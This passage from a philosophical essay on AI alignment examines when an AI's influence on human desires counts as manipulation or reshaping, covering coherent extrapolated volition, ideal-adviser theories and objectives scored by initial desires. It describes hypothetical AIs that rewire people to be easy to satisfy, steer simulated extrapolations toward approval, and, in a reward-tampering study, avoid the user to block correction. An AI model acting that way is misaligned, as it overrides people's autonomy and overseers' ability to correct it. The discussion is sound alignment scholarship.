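Ammann's own criterion is about control. The man who went to jazz concerts could have given up after the first one, while the cult made leaving difficult. This fits the accounts that treat manipulation as pressure. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is best but takes it for the sake of the relationship. The patient could have refused, but the doctor made that awkward. A companion app that displayed hurt messages whenever its user tried to log off would do something similar.

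A child usually can't refuse to learn to read and can't easily reverse it afterwards, but few people think this makes literacy an illegitimate influence on what the child later wants. One explanation is that reading gives the child more to choose from and doesn't override any settled view. If that is right, legitimacy depends partly on what the change does for the child, and not only on the child's control over it.

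Alice, by contrast, is still free to go back to her old diet but no longer wants to. That freedom protects people only if the change leaves them with some reason to use it. Reversibility also doesn't distinguish Bob from Diana, since both return to their original state as soon as the AI does nothing.

People sometimes want it to be harder to change their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Tonya, who has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Her friend Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her from returning. He is supporting her own decision, and many people would think he did the right thing overall, though it would have been better if he had found a way to help her without manipulation. This suggests that an influence can be manipulative without being illegitimate, all things considered, and that a complete ban on manipulation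 would sometimes leave people less able to live by their own decisions.

A request made in advance might justify similar help from an AI. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a recommender to influence them to learn more mathematics. They also suggest that a platform could ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month, take the answer into account, and later ask whether they approve of how they changed. Companies have a conflict of interest when people say they want to spend less time there.

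### Whose interest, and which direction

A maths tutoring program that chooses the order of exercises has an incentive to change its pupils. The change benefits them, and the program would be useless without it. Carroll and colleagues use this example to argue against the cautious proposal to treat all intentional influence on people as manipulation. They also contrast genuine interest in a video series with the feeling of having already put too much time into it to stop. A recommender can exploit that feeling to keep somebody watching for the company's benefit.

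Profit can't be the whole difference, since therapists and piano teachers also charge for their work. A manipulator may also be benevolent. The dean who had Beth brainwashed could have believed that she would be happier devoted to philosophy, and Muehlhauser and Helm's machine doesn't even have a goal apart from people having what they desire. If the desires it gives people determine what is in their interest, then it serves their interest better than any teacher does. To show that it fails to serve their interest, we need some other measure of what is good for them.

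Carroll and colleagues face the same difficulty when they try to define harm. If a system harms people whenever it moves them away from their initial state, then a news service harms its readers by informing them. Comparing people with how they would have changed without the system has the same problems as an inaction baseline, because they might have become more polarised on their own.

The remaining mark of a legitimate change is that whoever causes it would accept a different outcome, though some legitimate changes lack this mark. A civics teacher may want pupils to care about politics without minding which party they end up supporting, whereas a party recruiter minds very much. But a therapist who treats heroin addiction wouldn't be content if the client decided to go on using, and we don't hold that against the therapist.

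It seems more useful to ask whether the changer's preferred outcome depends on which desires are easiest to satisfy. Suppose a meal-planning assistant encourages a taste for lentils because its meals would score 9 out of 10 with lentil lovers and only 6 with fish lovers. If a new supplier reversed the two scores, the assistant would encourage fish instead. A dietitian who recommended lentils for the household's blood pressure would still recommend them. The therapist also passes this test, because the aim of getting the client off heroin depends on what heroin does to the client and would not change if addicts became easier to please.

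This comes closest to the definition of reshaping, but it isn't foolproof. Ann's parents encouraged her to paint partly because she could succeed at it, so a good influence can also depend on what is available. And a system that made people agree to anything would pass, for the same reason that yes-men defeated Armstrong's test for engineered fanatics.

Some definitions of manipulation also require intent. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. If the system adapted its behaviour to keep its influence over a person when circumstances changed, that would be evidence of intent. Without this requirement, a harmful and covert act that a system tried once at random during training could count as manipulation, although it seems more like an accident. However, there is no agreed way to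 measure intent.

Michael Klenk's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, avoids much of this. For Klenk, manipulators are negligent because they influence someone without caring whether their method reveals reasons for that person to think, feel or act as the manipulators wish. Training on thumbs-up ratings fits this description well, since it rewards a reply for its rating whether or not the reply gave the user a good reason for anything. The account also sensibly distinguishes playing jazz to a friend, which reveals what there is to like about it, from rewiring the friend's brain.

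The lentil household is then a mixed case. The method is largely fair, because eating good lentils is a reasonable way to discover what is good about them, but the assistant chose the direction of the change to raise its own score. I doubt many people would mind much about lentils. A fair method would be less reassuring if an assistant chose somebody's politics or friends in the same way, because a person can have good reasons to like each thing they see without knowing why they are seeing those things and not others.

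### Judgements that shift without anyone pushing

An AI that tries to respect legitimate changes must also tell them apart from noise. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how much people's moral judgements vary when nobody is trying to alter them. They showed participants pairs of hypothetical patients and asked which patient should get the only available kidney. Each description covered eight features, including the number of dependent children, the years of life the patient would gain, past violent crimes and time on the waiting list.

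Participants judged 60 pairs per session, over three to five sessions spanning up to two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the layout so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. Of the 1,410 people who took part, the analysis covers the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair about 6% to 20% of the time. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less so when the features were more evenly divided. These rates make simple before-and-after comparisons misleading. If someone departs from their usual answer at random 10% of the time, asking them twice will produce two different answers 18% of the time. A company that surveyed its users before and after a month with an assistant could find that much change even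 if the assistant had no effect.

Some of the variation looks systematic. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session to estimate how much weight the person gave each feature. The further apart two sessions were, the less closely the person's models matched, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Among the 147 people who were steadiest overall, the models became simpler over time, and these people relied increasingly on the feature they already considered most important.

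Concentrating on one feature could be growth, since people who have thought about dozens of cases may have worked out what matters to them. It could also be fatigue, since it is an easy way to get through 60 decisions. Another 153 people were unsteady both in their answers and in the weights they seemed to use. They may have been answering carelessly or may not have formed a settled view yet.

An AI should probably follow changes that occur because people have refined their views and ignore those that occur because people are tired, but the record of choices can look the same in both cases. One type of model, trained separately on each participant's answers, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group than for the steadiest one. Giving more weight to recent answers would improve the predictions if people had refined their views, but worsen them if people had become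 tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices.

The participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions, and larger changes might appear over years. The task itself might also have changed some participants' minds about who should get a kidney, since judging 60 pairs of patients several times over is an unusual experience.

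### Whether there is anything unshaped to protect

Kanwal and Tran take this last point much further. They draw on decades of psychology to argue that people construct their preferences through interaction, and that measuring a preference is one such interaction. People look more favourably on a medical treatment when a researcher describes it by its survival rate instead of its death rate, though the odds are identical. They often value something more after choosing it over an alternative. Tools and media also affect what people come to want by directing their attention.

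If this is right, there may be no original set of desires for an AI to leave alone. Every design encourages some desires over others, including one meant to be neutral. The objection is especially a problem for the fixed reading, because "the things people value now" would partly depend on who asked them and how.

Kanwal and Tran don't conclude that any influence is acceptable. They would let a system pursue people's wellbeing only within five constraints:

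- it must not create too much conflict between a person's wants, goals, commitments and values;
- the person must not be too dissatisfied with the course of events when looking back at the end;
- it must not shift their preferences too far or too fast compared with a baseline;
- it must not increase the factual errors in the beliefs behind their preferences;
- the less certain it is about what they want, the more it must keep their options open.

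Muehlhauser and Helm's machine could satisfy most of these. People who want only to lie on the ground have no inner conflict, have no regrets when they look back with their new desires, and needn't have any false beliefs. The last constraint weakens as the system becomes more certain of what people want, and a machine that wrote their desires would be very certain. The remaining constraint, a limit on how far and how fast preferences may shift, depends on the choice of baseline. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention works for preventing manipulation but not for cases such as addiction or discrimination, where people may need more help to change than the limit allows. They present the five constraints as one possible set.

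One good reply to the underlying objection comes from the debate about nudges. Some defenders of nudging argue that because a doctor has to describe an operation somehow, it can't be manipulative to choose the description deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people, and he deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but this doesn't excuse the shove. Similarly, even if an AI can't avoid shaping people's desires, it doesn't follow that it may shape them to be easy to satisfy.

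The evidence also suggests that some preferences are much less constructed than others. In the research that Kanwal and Tran cite, making a choice changes people's preferences mostly when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. On the easiest kidney decisions, people gave their usual answer about 94% of the time. The objection is persuasive about a choice between two unfamiliar brands of tea, but much less so about a mother's concern for her son, which doesn't depend on how a survey words the question.

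In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that people construct their preferences, but say people do so from reasons and values. A person's reasons can then support some changes of preference better than others, even if no preference was there from the start. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align a general-purpose assistant with the standards for a good assistant agreed on by the people it affects, instead of with its user's preferences at any particular time.

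Publicly agreed standards would restrict what the assistant does, whatever the user ends up wanting. A good human assistant whose client asked for help with her diet would not try to make her stop caring about her health, even if that left her more content. But if the client reconsidered the diet for reasons of her own, the assistant could help her drop it. This approach is vulnerable if AI systems change the public as well as the user, because people who had come to enjoy having assistants manage their desires might agree to standards that permit it.

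As Kanwal and Tran describe it, *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes recording values in "thick" representations, which include the norms, roles and obligations that give a value its meaning. It would require AI systems and institutions to justify what they do in those terms. A thin record of the mother's preferences might show only that she has a strong desire, and that the AI could satisfy an equally strong desire for a garden instead. A thick record would include the fact that she is worried because she is his mother and he is in danger. The proposal would then forbid the swap, because a garden is no substitute for getting him out.

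Kanwal and Tran object that the proposal describes what a coherent system would look like but provides no way to train one. The record is also hard to keep up to date, because roles and obligations can end legitimately, as when a nun loses her faith and leaves the convent. A system that held her to her vows because they were in the record would lock her into a role she had legitimately left, but a system that could revise the record by itself could release the mother from her obligations to her son.

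## What accounts based on idealised desires say

One long-standing way to decide when to revise a record of a person's values is to ask what the person would want if they knew more and thought better. For example, a nun who has lost her faith would presumably still want to leave the convent after learning every relevant fact, and a mother would still want her son out of the war zone. The best-known version for AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition.

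### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who has to choose between two boxes. One of them holds a diamond, which Fred wants. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred decides to take box A but in a sense wants box B, and calls this second want Fred's volition.

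A helper who knows where the diamond is could tell Fred, let him look inside both boxes, hand him box B, or quietly move the diamond into box A. Handing him the empty box because he asked for it doesn't seem like help. Yudkowsky gives four ways of stating what is wrong with it:

- Fred is disappointed when he opens box A, and would have been happier opening box B.
- He will predictably look back and wish he had chosen box B, whereas he would have been satisfied with that choice.
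- He wanted the box with the diamond in it, and chose box A only because he guessed that it was that box.
- If he had known which box held the diamond, he would have chosen box B.

Yudkowsky offers these as ways of stating a single problem, but if the helper can change Fred's desires, some can be true without the others. Suppose the helper gives him the empty box along with a pill that creates a passion for empty boxes. Fred is now delighted and has no regrets, so the complaints about disappointment and regret no longer apply. But a pill taken afterwards can't change the fact that he wanted the diamond when he chose, didn't know where it was, and would have chosen differently if he had known.

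But if the helper slips Fred the pill before he chooses, he wants an empty box from the start. A fully informed Fred would then ask for box A, and none of the four complaints would apply. Appealing to what he would have wanted with better information therefore protects him only if someone also specifies whether to inform Fred as he was before the pill or as he is after it.

### From Fred to humanity

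Fred's case involves adding a single fact. Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligent AI should apply the same method to everyone alive, with much larger additions. It would work out what people would want, and agree in wanting, under several conditions:

- They "knew more", as in the case of the boxes.
- They "thought faster", which also covers thinking better. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear.
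- They "were more the people we wished we were", so that their wishes about their own character count.
- They "had grown up farther together", influencing one another as people do, instead of each deciding alone.

Further clauses allow the AI to act only where the results converge and people's wishes support one another. They also let people's own wishes determine which of their desires count and how to interpret the result. A strong and clear preference of 10% of people might outweigh a mild and confused preference of 60%, so agreement isn't a simple majority. LessWrong's entry on the term notes that people also use it loosely, outside the context of building an AI, for what one idealised person would want.

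The clause about the people we wish we were can change a person's aims as well as their beliefs. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve, and explains that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind might find that he is acting out of hatred and that his explanation is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If a version of Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

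He suggests three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, and expects better ones to replace them:

- Spread is unpredictability. Fred might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can compute.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred might not want a banana if he had one, but complain indignantly if he didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the actual person. Fred would accept box B at once, might need long argument to accept his verdict on the murder, and might find the wishes of a far more developed Fred incomprehensible.

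Yudkowsky thinks that distant selves should have more power to forbid things than to demand them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant selves would value cheesecake enormously, for no reason we can understand. That may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Later in the paper, he decides that such rules might not belong in the AI's initial design, because they could make the programmers' mistakes too hard to correct.

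### The case against rewiring, step by step

Muehlhauser and Helm describe the rewiring machine and later recommend extrapolating people's values, but they don't go back to show how extrapolation would stop the machine. Yudkowsky doesn't discuss that machine at all. An argument can still be assembled from what they and he wrote:

1. The AI starts from people as they are before it acts.
2. It adds knowledge and reflection to them, and does not swap their aims for others.
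3. What those people would want is then a fact that later edits to them cannot alter.
4. Those people, so extrapolated, would refuse to be rewired.

An AI that acts on what they would want therefore leaves them unrewired.

Yudkowsky's AI starts from the wishes of "those billions now in existence". This phrase specifies whose wishes count but not at what time, and people alive today would still exist after the AI had changed their desires. It is natural to read the phrase as referring to their desires today, but that is an interpretation.

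Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* presents Yudkowsky's later view that what someone means by "right" is what their brain, as it is when they speak, would want after extrapolation, but that changing the brain would not change what is right. This resembles the argument that grass would stay green even if everyone's eyes changed.

Yudkowsky does argue for the second step. He points out that a process could imagine Fred replaced by a potted plant, read his wishes from the waving leaves, and be called "extrapolation", but Fred would object. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post that crazy88 co-wrote, describes how to avoid replacing the person. The AI builds a model that predicts how a person makes decisions, substitutes its own more accurate beliefs for theirs, and runs the model again. If the person was about to drink bleach, thinking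 it was water, the corrected model predicts that they would ask for water. This requires the AI to separate beliefs from aims, and the commenter acknowledges that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy.

On the third step, Yudkowsky writes that he wants estimating the answer to be "a question of simple fact". He says this to explain how an AI could make the estimate, not to protect anyone from being edited. The first two steps provide that protection, because if the question is what Fred would have wanted on Monday, nothing the AI does to him on Tuesday can change the answer. This makes the AI's learning uninfluenceable, as Armstrong and colleagues use the word.

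The point can be put in symbols. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a possible world w as how good "I" would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. Let J(θ, w) be how good a person in state of mind θ would judge w to be after such reflection. Let θ₀ be the person's state of mind before the AI acts, and θ_w their state of mind in world w. The definition could then mean either of two things:

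U(w) = J(θ₀, w)

U(w) = J(θ_w, w)

Both formulas involve ideal reflection, but only the one with θ_w rewards an AI for choosing a world whose inhabitants it has changed to approve of that world. The difference appears when extrapolated people, as well as actual ones, score the two worlds from the rewiring case.

| Desires used for scoring (invented figures) | World built to order | Lying on the ground |
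|---|---|---|
| Original people | 8 | 1 |
| Original people, extrapolated | 9 | 0 |
| Rewired people | 2 | 10 |
| Rewired people, extrapolated | 2 | 10 |

Extrapolation raises the built world's score from 8 to 9 because reflection resolves some of the contradictions in people's original desires. It makes no difference for the rewired people, who were not mistaken about anything. So idealising people's desires is not enough to rule out rewiring, and an account has to do that through its choice of which desires to idealise.

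The fourth step is a reconstruction and a prediction about people. It is plausible because most people dislike the idea of lying contentedly on the ground, and their dislike doesn't seem to depend on a factual error, since they already know they would be satisfied afterwards.

But Yudkowsky expects that a good future would horrify us in some ways, just as the America of 2000 would have horrified people in 1800. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A defender of the rewiring machine could say that our horror at lying on the ground is a similar prejudice. The reply has to be that learning and reflection would remove the horror at interracial marriage but not at being rewired. That seems right, though nobody has carried out the extrapolation.

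Yudkowsky also declines to guarantee that people would be safe from one another. If 80% of extrapolated humanity formed one bloc, he sees "a real possibility" that it would vote to make the other 20% grow up as selfish as the majority. He won't write a list of rights into the AI, because the programmers would then be imposing their own morality on everybody. As a safeguard, he proposes a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve it or stop it. The Arbital page adds another possible check, a yes-or-no vote based on the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. The argument against rewiring therefore applies to an AI that would change people's desires to make them easier to satisfy, but not to one that would change a minority because the majority, on reflection, wanted it to.

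### Changes that people might welcome

Someone who would refuse to be rewired might still want to change in particular ways. Muehlhauser and Helm describe Anthony, a sociopath who reads about the psychology of altruism and wishes he wanted to help others, and Ryan, who lost his sexual desire for his wife after a brain injury and wishes he still had it. An AI that gave each man the missing desire would be acting on a wish he already had, and it would have the same reason to act even if the new desire made him harder to satisfy.

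Extrapolating a change is different from making it. In the case of the planned murder, the AI reduces Fred's hatred only in a model, to find out what he would then think of killing Steve. Whether it should also reduce the real Fred's hatred is a separate question. He might prefer to get over it by himself, or to hear an argument from a friend.

Yudkowsky seems to want an AI that does little to reshape people's desires. He imagines it setting a few background rules for the world rather than optimising every detail of people's lives. He also guesses that people would be harmed if it argued with them or even showed them its reasoning, because they would start asking it for answers when they should be inventing their own philosophies. Such an AI would still influence people, though, because serving one privileged set of desires can change the person who has them. Derek, for example, would come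 to dislike the poet's life he had wanted.

### Ideal advisers

Philosophers developed similar theories long before anyone applied them to AI. The post that crazy88 co-wrote traces them to Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered identifying a person's future good with what they would now desire if they accurately foresaw all the consequences of their options. Richard Brandt (1979) asked which desires would survive vivid and repeated exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton (1986) held that a person's good is what a fully informed and rational version of them would want them to want in their actual circumstances.

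Railton's version relies on advice because informed and uninformed people need different things. In the post's example, someone who wants to see a film would benefit from looking up when it starts. A fully informed version of them already knows the time and so has no desire to look it up, but would advise the actual person to do so. Such theories are called ideal-adviser theories.

Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory of 1952 is easily confused with accounts based on idealised desires. Firth explained moral judgements by the reactions of an all-knowing and impartial observer. Accounts based on idealised desires instead use an ideal adviser, who is an improved version of the person whose good is in question and keeps that person's particular concerns.

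Muehlhauser and Helm recommend the ideal-adviser family partly because it may ease the two problems that led them to expect rewiring. They suggest that extrapolation may remove contradictions within a person, since people sometimes revise their preferences when they notice an inconsistency. It may also make different people's desires converge to some degree, for example if Johnny wants to worship Jesus, Abir wants to worship Allah, and both learn that neither exists. Under this proposal, the AI looks for consistent desires by modelling people's reflection, without having to operate on anyone's brain to create them.

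Reflection may leave some contradictions in place, but an AI can often help without removing them. The Arbital page gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The rewiring machine would rewrite their tastes to remove the contradiction. The page suggests giving them whichever topping they would pick from all three at once, or letting them choose and just making sure the pizza isn't poisoned.

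The post distinguishes ideal-adviser theories, which usually try to define what is valuable for a person, from coherent extrapolated volition, which is meant to help an AI find out. A method of finding out can still be useful if it gives a few wrong answers, even though those answers would refute a definition. But if extrapolation is only evidence of what people value, it can't explain why the rewired people's desires don't count as human values. Anyone who rejects rewiring on this ground needs the stronger claim that a person's values are whatever they would want after extrapolation from an unedited starting point.

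### Why anyone should defer to an idealised self

Idealising people can change them enormously. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and estimates that Fred would need years of education before he could specify how an AI should work. He asks whether today's Fred would even recognise the resulting person. If rewiring is objectionable because it replaces someone's outlook with an unfamiliar one, extrapolation may seem to have the same fault.

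The philosopher Connie Rosati raised two objections of this sort in 1995, which Norlin (1995) describes in a review. One is that people may not care what their adviser wants. The adviser must be able to feel empathy to understand how a tactless person's remarks hurt their friends. If the actual person has no empathy, they may not care about the adviser's wishes, much as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-lover would want them to.

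Rosati's other objection is that no single adviser could compare very different lives. A person normally has to be sympathetic to appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others, and has to be a different sort of person to appreciate a life of determined insensitivity. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would be too changeable to have a settled personality from which to prefer either.

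Norlin doubts that Rosati has shown such an adviser to be impossible, and thinks it is an empirical question whether real people would care about its wishes. He also points out that her arguments apply only to theories that require full information, so they might not apply to a theory that required only as much knowledge as people are capable of having. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends full-information theories by counting a person's ideals among their motivations. A tactless person who wished to be kinder would then have a reason of their own to listen to an empathetic adviser. Yudkowsky's clause about the people we wish we were works similarly.

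David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that desires create value should idealise them at all. He draws a comparison with a watch, which Sobel reports in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009). It makes sense to check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no such reason to check. Enoch argues that idealising desires likewise makes sense if desires help us detect what is good, but not if what is good depends on them.

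Sobel replies that informing a desire is meant to make it a desire for the thing as it really is. A woman who wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, wants a marriage the two of them couldn't have. Similarly, someone testing which flavour of ice cream they like best might clear their palate between flavours and make sure that no taste of toothpaste lingers. These precautions improve the test without assuming that any flavour is the right answer. Enoch was not persuaded, and responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

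Sobel's reply gives a good reason to tell Fred where the diamond is. It also explains why rewiring him is no substitute, since the pill doesn't give him a more accurate idea of empty boxes. But while the reply supports the part of extrapolation that adds accurate understanding, it doesn't obviously support the part that reduces Fred's hatred. Nor can it show that we should start with people as they are before the machine rewires them, since the rewired people may understand both lives perfectly well.

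Sobel had himself criticised full-information theories in 1994. One of his worries was that an adviser would have to know what incompatible experiences are like; for example, nobody can experience every possible first kiss as a first kiss. An adviser might sample one life at a time, forgetting each before starting the next, but recovering all the memories at the end might distort their judgement or drive them mad. An adviser used to a perfect existence might also conclude that the actual person would be better off dead. The adviser's views might also depend on the person's age when the extrapolation began.

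The post that crazy88 co-wrote suggests replacing the single adviser with a parliament of different extrapolated versions of the same person, who vote and trade with one another. This avoids the need for amnesia and gives the versions a way to settle their disagreements, although the post doesn't claim that it answers the worry about being better off dead. It also matters who is admitted to the parliament, because if rewired versions of the person could have seats, an AI might fill it with them.

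Most people already refuse to be rewired, and the relevant facts are easy to explain, so the case against rewiring requires little extrapolation from their present desires. Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life nobody should extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily accept, and that if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He allows an AI to go further. The case would be difficult if people's heavily idealised selves endorsed the rewiring while people today still refused, but it is hard to see why the idealised selves should override them.

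### When the order of the arguments matters

People sometimes reach different conclusions from the same information because they learned it in a different order. Suppose Maria must choose between the city she loves and her family's farm. If she spends a year on the farm first, she comes to find city life shallow, and a later year in the city doesn't change her mind. If she starts in the city, she comes to find the farm stifling, and a later year there doesn't change her mind either. She ends up knowing the same things in both cases, so "what Maria would want if she knew more" may have two answers.

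Yudkowsky would treat this as "spread", his term for unpredictability in what a person's idealised desires would be. The AI should work out the result in several ways and leave the options open where the results differ. Maria would then make her own choice, which seems sensible.

That answer works only if the AI has no stake in the result. If it found Maria easier to satisfy on the farm, it could simulate only the order that leads there. It would then be reshaping her in simulation and could justify what it did to the real Maria by pointing to her extrapolated wishes. The same method could defeat the argument against rewiring, because among all the ways to inform and educate seven or eight billion simulated people, some may make them content to lie on the ground.

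Yudkowsky's limits would make it harder for an AI to search for an extrapolation that accepts rewiring, though his stated concern is to avoid forcing agreement where none exists. He would accept a procedure that varies how far it extrapolates and tries at most two orders of evaluation, looking only for agreement. If it finds none, the AI should report that humanity doesn't want anything in the relevant sense. Suppose that each order has an independent 1% chance of producing people who would accept rewiring. A procedure that tries two orders has about a 2% chance of finding such a result, while one that tries 1,000 is almost certain to find one.

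Muehlhauser and Helm hope that neuroscience can make the starting point less ambiguous. They distinguish a brain system that evaluates actions by planning ahead from one that repeats whatever worked before. The planning system may contain a more consistent set of values, which researchers might extract and extrapolate. This could leave the AI fewer choices, but somebody would still have to decide that habit contributes only errors. Part of a person's affection for an old friend may be habit, and they might not want an AI to discard it.

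Even an AI that wasn't trying to steer the result could come across an argument that persuades people by exploiting a weakness in how they think. The Arbital page warns that looking at the internals of the process could be dangerous, because the simulated future might contain material that hacks the minds of the people who see it. It suggests an inspector much like the Last Judge. If the inspector's verdict were no, the programmers would see only that verdict. This might protect them, but it would not correct an extrapolation that such material had already distorted.

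### A forecast that changes what it forecasts

Yudkowsky's AI considers people as they are today and also looks ahead to find out whether our present choices threaten things we will later value. But the AI would be one of the main forces shaping that future. Yudkowsky says he is still thinking about the "order-of-evaluation problem", which is how to keep this from becoming an infinite recursion.

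Suppose the AI must decide between preserving a country's forests and building cities there, and people in a hundred years will treasure whichever it chooses. The AI can't consult those people before deciding, because its decision determines what they will say. It could look for a decision that the resulting people would approve of, but both decisions pass that test, as does rewiring everyone to love the ground. Relying on future people's approval therefore brings back the floating reading.

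He does solve a related problem, which is that defining wisdom as whatever you would call wisdom if you were wiser is circular. The AI can instead ask what you would call wisdom if you knew more and thought faster, model a version of you that is wiser by that definition, ask again, and keep track of the growing distance from where you started. Each step begins from a version of you that the AI has already modelled. This gives the extrapolation a definite starting point in the present person, but it doesn't help with future people whom the AI's own actions will have influenced.

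The Arbital page avoids most of the difficulty by asking for an abstract account of which changes in people's thinking are improvements, such as those that come from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. It does not ask what civilisation will think a thousand years from now, because the AI would affect the answer and because, if the AI did nothing, people might by then have "accidentally blissed themselves out" while modifying their own brains. The second reason also counts against using an inaction baseline as the standard. The page considers the whole proposal far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI and recommends a more limited task instead.

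An AI that starts from the desires of everyone alive today still has no earlier desires to consult for a child born ten years later, whose tastes it may influence from birth. The child's protection depends on what people alive today would want for their descendants. Most parents would presumably not want an AI to raise their grandchildren to be easy to please, but the initial extrapolation doesn't include the grandchildren's own desires.

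### Isolating the person who reflects

Another way to break the loop is to separate the reflection from the world the AI acts on. Indirect normativity approaches specify an AI's values indirectly, for example as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions (EA Forum, *Indirect normativity*). Coherent extrapolated volition is one such approach, and Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) offers a more exact one.

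Christiano defines the AI's goal by a calculation in which a simulated person in an isolated environment, with a vast amount of time and computing power, eventually settles how good each possible outcome is. The calculation would take far too long to run, so the AI would have to reason about what the result would be. Since the simulated person is hypothetical, nothing the AI does to real people can change the simulated person's verdict, and the definition doesn't refer to a future that the AI helps to create.

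The isolation has drawbacks. An AI might become powerful before it could reason reliably about such an abstract definition. The person in the calculation would also live in conditions unlike any actual human's, which gives more force to Rosati's question about why we should care what they want. Christiano thought the proposal was the first precisely specified goal that met a "not terrible" standard, meaning that pursuing it would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he didn't think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

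Yudkowsky specified that people should grow up together in the extrapolation, not "alone in a padded cell", partly because he thought social life helps make people kind. Muehlhauser and Helm consider this clause especially vulnerable. If simulated people influence one another, some may manipulate others, and the AI has to decide which of these influences to include.

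## Whether an objective can be written that does not reward reshaping

A designer who can't compute what humanity would want on reflection still has to give an AI something to maximise. Carroll and colleagues compare eight candidates, which differ in whose desires they use to evaluate outcomes. All eight are flawed, because some permit influence that people would object to and the others forbid so much that the AI can often do nothing.

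Let rₜ(θ) = R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ) be the score that a person in state of mind θ gives to what happens at step t. Real-time evaluation adds up rₜ(θₜ), and final evaluation adds up rₜ(θₙ). Both reward an AI for turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

### Scoring the future by present desires

An obvious fix is to base the objective on the desires people have before the AI acts. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard came to this idea by correcting his own 2001 proposal that AI should learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and treat it as a reward. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Hibbard concedes that such an AI might alter people so that they express more happiness.

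His replacement is a utility function with three arguments, u(hₘ, hₓ, h′). The AI learns a model of the world and its people from the history hₘ. People as they are at the end of the history hₓ then judge a possible future, h′. Hibbard makes the judges the people of the present:

u(hₘ, h′) = u(hₘ, hₘ, h′)

In Hibbard's proposal, the AI would have a model of each person explore a simulated future and score it from 0 to 1, then average the scores. Nothing it did to the real people afterwards could change those scores. Hibbard also leaves anyone who doesn't yet exist out of the average, because an AI could otherwise raise it by creating people who are easy to please.

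Carroll and colleagues formalise the fixed reading as initial evaluation, which maximises Σ rₜ(θ₀), the total reward over time as judged by people's original desires. This objective rules out the rewiring machine, because those desires favour the built world.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies a similar rule for agents that could tamper with their own reward functions. An ordinary agent adds up R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Θₜ is the reward function in place at step t. With the paper's rule, an agent choosing at step k adds up R(Sₜ; Θₖ), so it judges every future step by the reward function in place when it makes the choice.

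Whether such an agent protects its present reward function depends on how it plans. In a small simulated world, an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function starts out favouring rocks, and it changes to the right one only if the agent passes the user. The best policies are as follows:

- An ordinary agent rewrites the function so that rocks and diamonds both count, and collects both.
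- An agent that uses its present function, and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that uses its present function, but plans as if it would always follow that function, has no reason to avoid the user. It gets the correction and collects diamonds.

If a person's desires replaced the reward function, the second agent would try to preserve those desires, while the third would seem to have no reason to interfere with them. But the result for the third agent assumes that the reward function can't directly affect the world. A program may meet that condition, but desires don't, because people act on them. Suppose Ravi wants to run a marathon but dislikes running. An AI that scores the future by his present desires has a reason to make him enjoy running, because he will then train. This is reshaping by the usual definition,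 since the change in Ravi raises the AI's score, though he would probably be grateful for it.

### Lock-in and the reluctant poet

Initial evaluation always judges the AI by what people wanted at the start. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts running. By his scores at that moment, the AI should always show him conspiracy theories. If Bob later lost interest and wanted the AI to stop, its best policy would be to turn him back into a conspiracy theorist.

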